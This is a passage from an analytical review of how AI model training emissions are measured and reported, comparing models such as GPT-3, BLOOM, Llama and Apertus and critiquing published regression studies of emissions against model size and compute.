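Fischer tested models in use, not in training, and on a single desktop machine. The errors could be different on an eight-chip server at full load. Still, a 40% error is small compared with the range of published emissions. Reporting 60 kg instead of 100 kg shifts a model by 0.22 orders of magnitude, while published figures span many orders of magnitude. Errors of this size can't create or hide a strong relationship across models of very different sizes, but they can easily reverse the emissions ranking of two similar models.

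CodeCarbon's figures can also differ in what they include. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes the tool's total as measured GPU and processor energy plus estimated memory energy, multiplied by PUE to account for data-centre overhead such as cooling. However, Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns that the figures the Hub displays leave out data-centre heating and cooling. CodeCarbon can also be set to count only the program it is tracking instead of the whole machine, as *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) did. The Hub's emissions field has no standard place to record any of these choices.

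### What the developer counts

Meta's first three Llama reports all assumed that the GPUs drew their maximum power throughout training, according to Morrison and colleagues. When Morrison and colleagues trained their own OLMo models, they logged GPU power on one server several times a second and scaled the result up to the other servers. The measured power fluctuated between about 15% and 85% of the maximum.

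If the average was 85%, Meta's method would give a figure 18% higher than OLMo's for an identical run. A comparison of Llama with OLMo therefore can't separate the difference in method from any effect of model size or data.

Neither method includes the power used by the rest of the server, so Morrison and colleagues call their own estimates a lower bound. Corrections for this omission vary. Wang and colleagues add 20% to the GPU power plus a fixed 350 watts per server, which brings the total for eight A100s to about 1.3 times the GPUs' power. The measured factor for Olmo 3 was 1.74.

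Morrison and colleagues note that the first Llama report used the US average carbon intensity, the second did not specify a value and the third used a regional one. Emissions per kilowatt-hour vary more than fivefold between US subregions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on corporate accounting. Some of the difference in reported emissions between Llama generations could therefore come from the change in method.

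A larger discrepancy arises when a company contracts to buy clean electricity. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the data centre's local grid. Market-based accounting uses the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, including through renewable energy certificates, even if the local grid burns mostly coal. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B lists location-based emissions of 8,930 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero.

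A dataset that mixes the two methods can make a huge model appear to emit less than a student's fine-tuning project. Analyses are also likely to exclude reported emissions of zero, because zero has no logarithm and can look like an error. Castaño and colleagues removed zeros from their data as probable errors. Excluding zeros could remove large models in particular, because the companies most able to buy clean power also train the largest models.

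Location-based figures use the average emissions intensity of the surrounding grid, which does not reflect electricity that data centres generate on site. This is a growing problem because about 30% of planned US data-centre capacity is due to run on power generated on site, mostly from natural gas, according to the same white paper.

Reported emissions also depend on which activities are counted. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) estimates 24.7 tonnes for the final training run, counting only the power that the computation itself added. Including equipment manufacturing and the project's other electricity use raises the total to 50.5 tonnes. A dataset that used the narrower count for one model and the broader count for another would show a twofold difference between two identical runs.

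Gaps can be much wider when outsiders have to guess the details. The white paper describes a 2021 estimate by Patterson and colleagues, some of them at Google, that was 88 times lower than a 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues. It attributes the gap to Google's actual hardware, data-centre efficiency and electricity, but much of the gap came from a disagreement about how much computation the job had needed.

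### Which model the emissions belong to

Developers often publish one emissions figure for a whole family of models. Google, for instance, reported only the combined emissions from pretraining the first Gemma models.

Meta disclosed about 65 tonnes of emissions for its whole Code Llama family of programming models, which came in three sizes (7, 13 and 34 billion parameters) with three versions of each. If a researcher copies 65 tonnes into the row for each of the nine models, the dataset contains 585 tonnes, and training the 34B model appears to have emitted exactly as much as training the 7B one. Dividing the total equally gives about 7 tonnes each, which corrects the total but still shows no effect of size. Dividing it in proportion to the number of parameters produces an elasticity of exactly 1 within the family, but only because the researcher assumed it. The only safe option is to treat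 the family as a single observation, because its total contains no information about how emissions vary with size.

Fine-tuned models raise a similar problem, because their pages may repeat the emissions of the model they started from. Wang and colleagues list the same disclosed figure, 11.25 tonnes, for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1 and for v1-5, which its developers made by training an earlier v1 model further. Copied repositories also duplicate figures. Wang and colleagues removed 1,411 of 6,638 popular repositories as duplicates. The 5,380-tonne figure for Cosmos-Reason1-7B remained in a copy after it had disappeared from the original page.

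Reporting a fine-tuned model's total emissions, including those from training its base model, can be reasonable because the fine-tuned model could not exist without the base. But the total can be much larger than the emissions from fine-tuning alone. For K2, it is about 40 times as large. Hugging Face's format lets developers label a model "fine-tuning" without specifying which of the two figures they are reporting. If some entries for fine-tuned models include the base model's emissions, fine-tuning will appear closer to pretraining in emissions than it is. The size of this bias depends on how many developers included the base model's figure.

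### What the law requires

Wang and colleagues conclude that existing carbon-accounting rules don't cover the AI industry adequately. The main legal duty for individual models is in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, along with the computation and time used for training. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027.

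In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models, so the energy requirement appears unaffected.

This requirement will do little to improve public data. It covers energy, not emissions, and providers have to give the documentation to the authorities only on request. Most open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as a systemic risk.

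The duty also doesn't cover small models or most fine-tuned ones. The European Commission's guidance sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at about 10^23 operations, slightly more than it takes to train a 7B model on 2 trillion tokens. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duty only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centres to report their energy use, but for the whole site and not for each model trained there.

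## How electricity and hardware separate similar models

Asking developers directly avoids many of the gaps in public model pages. In *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) sampled 500 papers published from 2012 to 2021 and emailed the first authors to ask where they had trained their models, on what hardware and for how long. The papers covered image classification, object detection, machine translation, question answering and named entity recognition (picking out names in text). The researchers received replies about 77 papers, a response rate of 15.4%, with details of 95 models.

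Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia calculated emissions for all 95 models by multiplying the chip's rated power by the total processor-hours and by the average carbon intensity of the local grid that year. They had no PUE figures, so they left out data-centre overhead for every model. Using one method removes most of the accounting differences that distort self-reported figures. However, developers who are willing to share these details may not be typical.

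### Why training time and electricity source stand out

When emissions are a product of three factors, a factor can cause large differences only if it varies a lot itself. In this sample, some of the factors vary much more than others.

| Factor | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (processor-hours) | 0.25 | over 400,000 | over 1.6 million |
| Carbon intensity of energy sources (g per kWh) | 11 | 680 | about 60 |
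| Rated power of the five most common chips (watts) | 180 | 450 | 2.5 |

Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia therefore identify training time and the source of electricity as the main drivers of emissions, and chip power as a minor one. They report energy use of about 10 kWh to more than 10,000 kWh, but the training times imply a wider range. Fifteen minutes on a 300-watt chip uses 0.075 kWh, and 400,000 hours on the same chip uses 120,000 kWh. The calculated emissions range from less than 10 kg to around 100 tonnes.

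Some of the paper's summary figures need correcting. It gives average emissions of 487 tonnes for models from 2015–2016 and 2,020 tonnes for models from 2020–2022, but all 95 models together emitted 253 tonnes, so the averages are presumably in kilograms. The paper also counts 34 models as using low-carbon energy, which seems to include 12 that ran mainly on oil. Of the other 22, 19 used hydroelectricity and three used nuclear power.

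The average carbon intensity was 512 g per kWh for models trained mainly with coal power and 101 g for those trained mainly with hydroelectricity, a fivefold difference. Individual grids can differ much more. Some Canadian provinces in the sample were as low as 1.3 g, so a few hydro-powered models emitted about a hundredth as much as coal-powered models that used similar amounts of energy.

A rough calculation suggests that the grid accounts for about 5% of the variation in log emissions, assuming that every model had the average carbon intensity for its main energy source and that carbon intensity is unrelated to training time. Training times span six orders of magnitude, which in a sample of 95 suggests a standard deviation of about 1.2 orders. The standard deviation of carbon intensity, using the averages, is 0.27 orders. Some grids are much cleaner than these averages, but even if all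 19 hydro-powered models had used electricity with a carbon intensity of 10 g per kWh, the grid's share would be less than a quarter.

Most of the variation therefore comes from training time, which itself depends on model size and dataset size in the emissions formula. A model usually takes a long time to train because it is large, processes a lot of data, or both. Slow chips and inefficient code can also lengthen training.

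The survey results cannot separate these causes, because Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia did not ask in their email about parameters, tokens or whether the model started from an existing one. They leave for future work the questions of how much added parameters contribute and how energy is split between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their only evidence on dataset size comes from translation, where the English–French models seemed to emit more than the English–German ones. The standard English–French dataset is almost four times as large as the English–German one.

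Hardware still matters, because chips differ in how much work they do with the same amount of electricity. Rated power measures only how fast a chip uses electricity. A newer chip may draw the same power as an older one and finish in a fraction of the time, and in this calculation the saving appears as a shorter training time.

### The same model on different chips

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), the paper with the 88-fold lower estimate mentioned earlier, shows how large the saving can be. Patterson and colleagues used power measurements for each chip to estimate the emissions of training one translation model, with 210 million parameters, in three settings. The amount of computation is the same in every row.

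| Setting | Energy (kWh) | Emissions on the local grid's mix (kg) | Emissions after clean-energy purchases (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 GPUs, average US data centre | 316 | 136 | 136 |
| P100 GPUs, Google's Iowa data centre | 221 | 106 | 18 |
| TPU v2 chips, Google's Iowa data centre | 40 | 19 | 3 |

The Iowa data centre needs less energy because its PUE is 1.11, compared with a US average of 1.59. Replacing the GPUs with Google's TPU v2 chips then cuts energy use by a factor of 5.5. The GPUs are rated at 300 watts and the TPUs at 280, so comparing rated power would miss nearly all of this saving.

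Emissions fall 42-fold from the first row to the last without any change to the model or its training. However, a factor of six comes from Google's purchases of clean electricity, which Patterson and colleagues match to consumption hour by hour on the same local grid. Hourly matching is stricter than buying certificates to cover a year's use, but it is still market-based accounting. Iowa's grid emitted slightly more per kilowatt-hour than the US average, and the reduction is about sevenfold when calculated from that grid's actual electricity mix.

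The same choice affects the paper's claim that location changes emissions by a factor of 5 to 10 even within one country and one company. Before clean-energy purchases are counted, the carbon intensity of the Google data centres it covers ranges from 201 to 545 g per kWh. That is a factor of only 2.7, and the highest figure is for a data centre in Taiwan.

Correcting for hardware afterwards with datasheet figures is hard. NVIDIA's V100 GPU should be 1.5 times as efficient as Google's TPU v3, based on rated performance per watt, but the TPU v3 was twice as efficient in Patterson and colleagues' measurements on large language models.

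### GPT-3 and BLOOM

GPT-3 and BLOOM are almost exactly the same size, but GPT-3's training emissions were 22 times as high as BLOOM's. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in a Microsoft data centre, and an international group of researchers trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

| | GPT-3 | BLOOM | GPT-3 divided by BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 175 | 176 | 0.99 |
| Tokens processed (billions) | 300 | 366 | 0.82 |
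| Operations (10^23) | 3.14 | 3.87 | 0.81 |
| Chip | V100 | A100 | – |
| Processor-hours (millions) | 3.55 | 1.08 | 3.3 |
| Energy (MWh) | 1,287 | 433 | 3.0 |
| Carbon intensity (g per kWh) | 429 | 57 | 7.5 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 552 | 24.7 | 22 |

The GPT-3 figures come from Patterson and colleagues, except the token count, which is calculated from the number of operations. BLOOM's token count comes from *BLOOM* (2022), the paper introducing the model, and its number of operations is calculated using the rule of six. Luccioni and colleagues calculate BLOOM's energy use by multiplying 1,082,990 GPU-hours by the A100's rated 400 watts, which gives 433,196 kWh. At 57 g per kWh, the emissions are 24.7 tonnes.

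The 22-fold gap in emissions is the product of a threefold difference in energy use and a 7.5-fold difference in the carbon intensity of the electricity. On a logarithmic scale, carbon intensity accounts for about 65% of the gap and energy use for 35%. Neither model size nor the amount of data explains any of it. BLOOM is slightly larger than GPT-3 and processed more tokens, so with the same chips and electricity it would have emitted about 23% more.

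The difference in energy between GPT-3 and BLOOM comes mostly from the chips. GPT-3's V100s averaged 24.6 trillion operations a second each. BLOOM's A100s averaged about 99 trillion, four times as many, judging by its total computation and GPU-hours. Their fastest configuration reached 156 trillion. GPT-3 used about 3.7 times as much energy per operation as BLOOM.

Part of that gap comes from how the two estimates count energy. GPT-3's figure covers the whole server, at a measured 330 watts per chip, and includes a PUE of 1.10, while BLOOM's covers only the GPUs. Luccioni and colleagues also measured the part of the supercomputer that BLOOM used, including its network and cooling, which drew about 200 kW in total during training. Over the 118-day run, that comes to about 570 MWh and 32 tonnes. Using these totals reduces the gap between the models to about 17-fold, the product of a factor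 of 2.3 for energy and the same factor of 7.5 for the grid.

Luccioni and colleagues get a higher figure, about 39 tonnes excluding manufacturing, by adding 257 MWh of idle energy to the original 433 MWh. This probably counts some energy twice, because a GPU's rated power already includes the power it draws when idle. The estimate of emissions from idle energy has also changed a lot, from 45 tonnes in *BLOOM* to 14.6 tonnes later.

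GPT-3's carbon intensity is the less certain of the two, because Patterson and colleagues had no figure for the Microsoft data centre and used the US average. The US data centres in their paper ranged from 201 to 478 g per kWh. If GPT-3's data centre was in that range, training the model emitted between about 260 and 615 tonnes, or 10 to 25 times BLOOM's published figure. The difference between the grids would still account for a factor of at least 3.5.

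OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, is a closer match for BLOOM because the two had a similar training set-up. BLOOM used about a third more energy than OPT (433 MWh compared with 324), but OPT emitted nearly three times as much carbon (70 tonnes compared with 25) because its grid was more carbon-intensive, at 231 g per kWh. With the single PUE and carbon intensity that *LLaMA* uses for every model, BLOOM's emissions would be about 183 tonnes and OPT's about 137, which reverses the ranking.

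Emissions estimates can therefore be badly wrong when outsiders have to guess where a model was trained. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates missing details for many models and puts BLOOM at 220 tonnes. Published totals for BLOOM are 50 to 80 tonnes and include more than the final run's electricity. The study attributes the error to its assumptions about where BLOOM was trained and what electricity it used.

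### Region and time of day

GPT-3 and BLOOM were trained on different chips as well as in different locations. In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022), Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues isolated the effect of location. They recorded how much electricity GPUs used to train or fine-tune 11 models, then calculated what each run would have emitted in 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud during 2020. Nine regions were in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia.

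Emissions from training a small version of BERT, a language model, on eight V100 GPUs for 36 hours ranged from 7 kg in the cleanest region to 26 kg in the dirtiest. The month of training made little difference within a region. A full training run of a 6.1-billion-parameter language model would have emitted an estimated 21 to 78 tonnes, depending on the region, but only 13% of the run was completed.

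The roughly fourfold difference between regions matters a great deal to anyone choosing where to train a given model, but it explains little of the difference in emissions between the 11 models, whose energy use ranged from 0.02 kWh to 13,812 kWh, a factor of about 700,000. Even if the smallest job ran in the dirtiest region and the largest in the cleanest, the largest would still emit well over 100,000 times as much. If developers' choice of region is unrelated to model size, regional differences add scatter to the link between size and emissions without changing its slope, but the slope will be too low if developers of large models tend to choose cleaner grids.

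Dodge and colleagues used marginal carbon intensity, which measures emissions from the power plants that increase their output when demand rises. The figures for BLOOM and GPT-3 use the average for all the electricity on the grid. Average intensity divides existing emissions among users, so marginal intensity is better for estimating how moving a job would change emissions. The two can differ widely because gas or coal plants often meet extra demand, even on a grid that is clean on average. This is probably one reason why Dodge and colleagues found a fourfold range while Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia found much larger differences between grids. Moving GPT-3's training to France might also have avoided fewer emissions than the average intensities suggest.

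The time of day had a smaller effect than the region. In the central US, starting a six-hour BERT fine-tuning job at midnight instead of 6 a.m. raised emissions by up to 8%. Dodge and colleagues also simulated two ways of scheduling jobs to reduce emissions. A flexible start delays the job by up to 24 hours and then runs it without a break. Pause and resume stops the job whenever the grid's carbon intensity is high, extending the total time by up to 24 hours or to at most double the job's length.

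| Job | Length of the original run | Saving from a flexible start within 24 hours | Saving from pausing, up to 24 extra hours | Saving from pausing, up to double the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 201 (image classifier) | under half an hour | 25.9% | 27.1% | 3.1% |
| BERT fine-tuning | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT pretraining | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| 6.1B language model (13% of a full run) | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% |

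These are averages over all 16 regions; in the best region, pausing cut the large model's emissions by about 25%. A short job can fit entirely into the cleanest part of the day, while a week-long job runs through both clean and dirty hours whenever it starts. Doubling the time allowed helps long jobs more because they gain days, while a 20-minute job gains only 20 minutes.

The simulations assume perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity, so for long jobs the savings are upper limits. They also assume that pausing and restarting uses no energy. Even at these limits, the average effect of timing is too small to matter much when comparing models whose emissions differ tenfold or more.

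### Recent models on low-carbon electricity

Differences between grids matter just as much for newer models. Lucie 7B, a French open-source model, and the 7B base model of Olmo 3 have about the same number of parameters and were both trained on H100 GPUs. Lucie's training ran on Jean Zay in France, as BLOOM's did, while Olmo 3's ran in Texas, where the grid's carbon intensity was 332 g per kWh.

| | Lucie 7B | Olmo 3 7B base |
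|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU-hours | 574,564 | 246,513 |
| Emissions (tonnes) | 21.1 | 104.7 |
| Emissions per GPU-hour (g) | 37 | 425 |

Lucie used 2.3 times as many GPU-hours as Olmo but produced a fifth of the emissions. At Olmo's rate per GPU-hour, Lucie would have emitted about 244 tonnes. Lucie's total is lower even though *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) includes a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware, which Morrison and colleagues leave out of the figure for Olmo.

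Apertus is a much larger example. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training the larger version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about 21 times as many as training GPT-3. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that this used about 5 GWh, only four times as much energy as GPT-3. Newer hardware and more efficient training therefore offset most of the increase in computation.

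The 5 GWh estimate is based on an assumed 560 watts per chip module. The paper also reports about 6 million GPU-hours, which at 560 watts would come to only 3.4 GWh, so the 5 GWh estimate probably includes interruptions and other overheads.

The supercomputer runs on hydropower, but estimating its emissions still requires a carbon intensity, and published values for hydropower differ sixfold. *ClimateGPT* (2024), which describes language models for questions about climate change, uses 24 g per kWh. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) uses 4 g per kWh for run-of-river plants, which rely on a river's natural flow instead of a large reservoir. Training Apertus would have emitted 120 tonnes at the higher value and 20 tonnes at the lower. At the US average used for GPT-3, it would have emitted about 2,100 tonnes.

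Apertus probably emitted no more than about a fifth as much as GPT-3, despite needing far more computation. This estimate depends on counting the electricity as hydropower. If the centre buys hydropower through a contract but draws electricity from the general grid, a location-based estimate would use the average carbon intensity of Swiss electricity, which is likely to be higher.

The grid can also distort a comparison between training from scratch and building on an existing model. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining the original models to add image and audio understanding, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. This took about 1.1 GWh, less than a quarter of the energy of the original pretraining, and emitted about 26 tonnes at 24 g per kWh. At the US average, it would have emitted about 470 tonnes, nearly four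 times as much as the original pretraining did on hydropower.

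## What regressions on thousands of estimated models show

Few developers publish usable emissions figures, so a study of thousands of models has to estimate most of them. Wang and colleagues examined the disclosures of 5,227 popular Hugging Face models and estimated the models' combined training emissions at about 60,000 tonnes, give or take 24,000.

The method depends on how much each developer disclosed. The repository counts below include duplicates that the researchers later removed.

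| Information available | Basis of the estimate | Repositories | Share of estimated emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed (hardware, chip-hours or compute) | Chip-hours, power and grid, or compute | 742 | 33% |
| Enough to calculate compute | Compute, with typical hardware | 2,623 | 60% |
| Number of parameters at most | Parameters, or the average of similar models | 3,273 | 7% |

For language models, the researchers estimate compute with the rule of six. They add 50% for mixture-of-experts models, because sending tokens to different parts of the network slows the chips down. If a developer doesn't name a chip, they usually assume an A100. If the location is missing, they use the carbon intensity of the organisation's home country or a world average of 0.445 kg per kWh.

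The margin of 24,000 tonnes comes from assumed errors of 10%, 55% and 120% for the three groups, weighted by their share of emissions. This calculation assumes that all the errors run in the same direction. A wide margin is sensible because, although independent errors in thousands of models would largely cancel out, a wrong assumption about the typical chip would affect thousands of estimates at once. The total also depends heavily on a few models, with Llama 3.1 405B alone accounting for about 14%.

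### The two regressions

Wang and colleagues fitted two regressions to fill the gaps, apparently using the few hundred models with detailed information. One predicts emissions from compute and the other from the number of parameters. The 95% intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Regression | Predictor | Coefficient | 95% interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training compute | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.90 | Doubling goes with 1.8 times the emissions |
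| Compute | Carbon intensity | 0.85 | 0.14 to 1.56 | Doubling goes with 1.8 times the emissions |
| Compute | H100-class chip | −0.83 | −1.48 to −0.18 | 56% lower than A100-class |
| Compute | Other chips | 0.63 | −0.13 to 1.39 | 88% higher than A100-class, not significant |
| Size | Parameters | 1.45 | 1.35 to 1.56 | Doubling goes with 2.7 times the emissions |
| Size | Carbon intensity | 0.34 | −0.15 to 0.83 | Not significant |
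| Size | Instruction-tuned | −1.00 | −1.58 to −0.42 | 63% lower |

Instruction-tuned models are language models fine-tuned to follow users' requests. Both regressions use natural logarithms, so a coefficient of −1.00 multiplies emissions by e^−1.00, or about 0.37. Emissions are therefore 63% lower than those of other models of the same size on the same electricity grid.

Emissions are proportional to the grid's carbon intensity by definition, so the weak result for carbon intensity in the size regression does not show that the grid is unimportant. The coefficient should be close to 1 if the other causes of emissions are unrelated to the grid, but its interval excludes 1, which suggests a problem with the data. Developers disclose where training took place for only 54 of the popular models, and wrong guesses about location would pull the coefficient toward zero. Models trained on dirtier grids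 may also have processed less data, and the size regression does not account for the amount of data.

### Why the elasticity for parameters is above 1

In the emissions formula, doubling the parameters doubles emissions if the amount of data stays the same. An elasticity of 1.45 is possible because larger models also tend to process more data, and the estimate from the size regression includes the effect of that data.

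| How data changes with model size | Elasticity | Emissions when size doubles | Emissions when size rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| Wang and colleagues' estimate | 1.45 | 2.7 times | 28 times |
| Grows in proportion to size | 2 | 4 times | 100 times |

Real models come close to both limits. *Training tokens per parameter*, a table from the AI research group Epoch AI, lists 2 trillion tokens for both the 7B and the 70B versions of Llama 2, so the larger version needed about ten times the compute. The upper limit corresponds to a rule that DeepMind researchers proposed in 2022. They found that, as compute grows, the best results come from increasing parameters and tokens at the same rate. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and processed 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

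If emissions are proportional to compute, an elasticity of 1.45 implies that a model ten times as large processes about 2.8 times as many tokens (10^0.45). If emissions instead rise with compute at Wang and colleagues' own elasticity of 0.83, the figure is about 5.6 times.

Mixing fine-tuned and pretrained models may also make the slope steeper. Many small models on Hugging Face are classifiers or search tools fine-tuned from an existing model with little compute. The size regression distinguishes only instruction-tuned models, so it groups any other fine-tuned models with pretrained ones. If those other fine-tuned models are mostly small, part of the apparent effect of size comes from training type.

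Release date, which the regression does not include, is another possible confound. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in downloadable language models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, so a recent 7B model has probably been trained on far more data than an older one. The direction of any bias depends on whether the newer models in the sample are larger or smaller than the older ones.

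A different sample gives a lower elasticity. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* covers 234 models from Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that energy use per parameter is mostly constant across model sizes and slightly lower in larger models, which implies an elasticity of about 1 or a little less. If the elasticity of energy use were 1.45, energy per parameter would rise 2.8-fold with every tenfold increase in size. This is only a rough check, because the finding comes from a plot with no fitted slope. Just 30 of the 234 models have a listed base model, so the lower elasticity is consistent with the idea that fine-tuned models steepen the slope in Wang and colleagues' sample.

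Agarwal and Chakraborti's coefficient was even lower, 0.38 or 0.87 depending on the logarithm they used, but they also held the number of commits constant. An elasticity for model size evidently depends on which models are in the sample and which other factors are in the regression, so none of these figures is a general rule for how much more a larger model will emit.

### Emissions calculated from compute

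A more basic problem with the compute regression is that some of its emissions figures were themselves calculated from compute. Wang and colleagues describe the emissions as observed in one place and as estimated in another, and many of them are estimates. If a developer disclosed the compute and the hardware but not the training time, the researchers calculated the time from the compute and the emissions from the time. In those cases, emissions equal compute multiplied by carbon intensity and a constant for the type of chip, so regressing emissions on compute partly recovers the formula used to calculate the emissions.

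The paper does not report how many emissions figures this affects, but its other counts give a minimum. It lists 606 models with detailed information. Among all the popular models, only 292 have usable emissions figures, 179 have a training time and 15 have an electricity figure. Even if no model were in more than one of these groups, they would cover at most 486 of the 606, leaving at least 120 with emissions calculated from compute. The actual number is probably much higher because the groups overlap.

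The result for H100-class chips is circular in the same way. Wang and colleagues assume that an A100 draws 400 watts and reaches 35% of its peak speed, while an H100 draws 600 watts and reaches 45% of a peak about three times as high. On these assumptions, an H100 uses 63% less electricity per operation. The regression's figure of 56% therefore mostly reproduces these assumptions. H100s are more efficient, but this regression adds little evidence on how much.

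When emissions are calculated from compute on a given chip and grid, their elasticity with respect to compute is 1 by construction. The lower estimate of 0.83 must come from other models or from differences that the regression doesn't control for. For example, developers of larger models may use better chips within the same broad class. Errors in the compute figures would also lower the estimated elasticity for models with independently disclosed emissions.

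*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* suggests that large training runs use their chips about as efficiently as small ones. For 100 models, it compares actual chip-hours with compute divided by the chip's peak speed. The slope on logarithmic scales is 1.0, with an R squared of 0.98. This result is also partly circular. The researchers first removed 19 models whose chips appeared to run below 10% or above 100% of peak speed, which makes a slope near 1 more likely, and some of the compute figures in the database come from hardware details.

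Because its elasticity is 0.83 instead of 1, the compute regression predicts emissions that are far too high for very small runs and far too low for very large ones. For the earlier example of a 7B model trained on 2 trillion tokens, it predicts 42 tonnes, almost the same as the formula's 41. For fine-tuning that model on 100 million tokens, it predicts 11 kg, while the formula gives 2 kg. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI lists at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, it predicts about 2,900 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, while Meta disclosed 8,930 tonnes.

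### How well size predicts emissions

To test their regressions, Wang and colleagues randomly selected 70% of the models with detailed information, removed some of the details, and compared the regressions' predictions with the original figures.

| Main information kept | Models | Mean error (tonnes) | Median relative error | 90th percentile of relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 312 | 62 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
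| Parameters | 123 | 111 | 0.99 | 1.92 |

Relative error is the difference between the predicted and original figures, divided by the original. A median of 0.57 means that half the predictions from compute fell between 43% and 157% of the original figure. For predictions from parameters, the equivalent range is 1% to 199%. Predicting zero emissions for every model would give a median relative error of 1.00, so by this measure the regression on parameters does hardly better.

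The researchers interpret the 90th percentile of relative error, 1.92, as meaning that 90% of the predictions from parameters are within about a factor of two. This is too generous, because an overestimate with a relative error of 1.92 is 2.9 times the original figure. The percentile also sets no limit on underestimates, because their relative error can never exceed 1, even when the prediction is a thousand times too low.

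Compute is probably the better predictor, but the experiment exaggerates its advantage. Many of the original figures were calculated from compute, so the test partly compares compute with itself. The two tests also use different numbers of models. The researchers seem to have tested the regressions on the same models they fitted them to, which makes both sets of errors look smaller than they would be for new models.

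Predictions based on model size can be far off. If the size regression uses the same units as the compute regression, it predicts 1.6 tonnes for a 7B model on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh, but Touvron and colleagues reported 31.22 tonnes for Llama 2 7B. The regression describes a typical 7B model in the sample, and many 7B models there probably processed far fewer than Llama 2 7B's 2 trillion tokens.

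Size can still account for much of the variation in emissions across models of very different sizes. The paper's regression tables give no R squared, but the standard error for parameters allows a rough calculation. The number of parameters accounts for between 50% and 85% of the variation in log emissions that carbon intensity and instruction tuning leave unexplained, depending on how many models the regression used. Predictions for individual models can nevertheless be poor. Because emissions span several orders of magnitude, a regression can distinguish a 100-million-parameter model from a 70-billion-parameter one and be wrong by a factor of ten for either. The percentage is also partly circular, because the compute estimates use the number of parameters.

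Wang and colleagues also checked their full method against the 292 models with disclosed emissions. After they excluded the 5% of estimates with the largest relative errors and the 5% with the smallest, about 74% were within a factor of two of the disclosed figures. This check used whatever information was available for each model, so it is weak evidence about size alone. It also may not be fully independent, because the estimate for BLOOM is exactly the disclosed 24.7 tonnes, which suggests that the researchers carried the figure over. For Llama 3 70B, they estimated 1,010 tonnes, while Meta disclosed 1,900.

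### The 66% that does not measure the effect of compute

The paper also attributes 66% of the uncertainty in its estimates to compute, 27% to hardware and data-centre overhead, and 7% to the grid. These percentages show how much each input contributes to the possible error in the estimate for a given model, not how much of the difference between models each factor explains.

The researchers got these percentages by varying compute by 30%, hardware and overhead by 20%, and carbon intensity by 10%. When an estimate is a product of several factors, each factor's share of the variance is roughly proportional to the square of its percentage error. The squares of 30, 20 and 10 are 900, 400 and 100, which gives shares of 64%, 29% and 7%. The published result therefore comes almost entirely from the error sizes the researchers chose. The grid's 7% share is based on a possible error of 10% in its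 carbon intensity, but the carbon intensity of actual grids can differ fortyfold or more.

### Emissions per operation

Emissions divided by compute can be used to compare how cleanly developers trained their models, regardless of how much training they did. Wang and colleagues call this ratio AI training carbon intensity and give an average of 0.14 tonnes per exaFLOP (10^18 operations), which would be 140 kg, for models other than fine-tuned ones.

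The unit must be wrong, because at that rate Llama 3.1 405B would have emitted about 5.3 million tonnes, nearly 90 times the paper's total for all 5,227 models. The paper's chip assumptions, which allow for servers and cooling, imply that on the world-average grid an A100 emits about 0.71 kg per 10^18 operations and an H100 about 0.25 kg.

Measurements from Google support the lower figures. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the electricity use of five types of TPU across the company's data centres. The chips and their servers used between 0.86 and 2.53 kWh per 10^18 operations. Generating that electricity emits 316 to 929 grams at the average carbon intensity of Google's local grids. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports 195 grams for Ironwood, a newer chip.

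| Model or chip | Emissions per 10^18 operations (grams) |
|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, hydropower at 24 g per kWh | 18 |
| BLOOM, A100s in France | 64 |
| Google's Ironwood chip | 195 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 235 |
| Llama 2 7B | 372 |
| Google's TPU v4 chip | 793 |
| GPT-3, V100s | 1,760 |
| Average as printed by Wang and colleagues | 140,000 |

Each model's emissions per operation are its published or estimated emissions divided by its compute, and the figures differ in how much of the server and data centre they include. Even so, GPT-3 emitted about 100 times as much per operation as Apertus, so differences in hardware and electricity can offset a hundredfold difference in compute.

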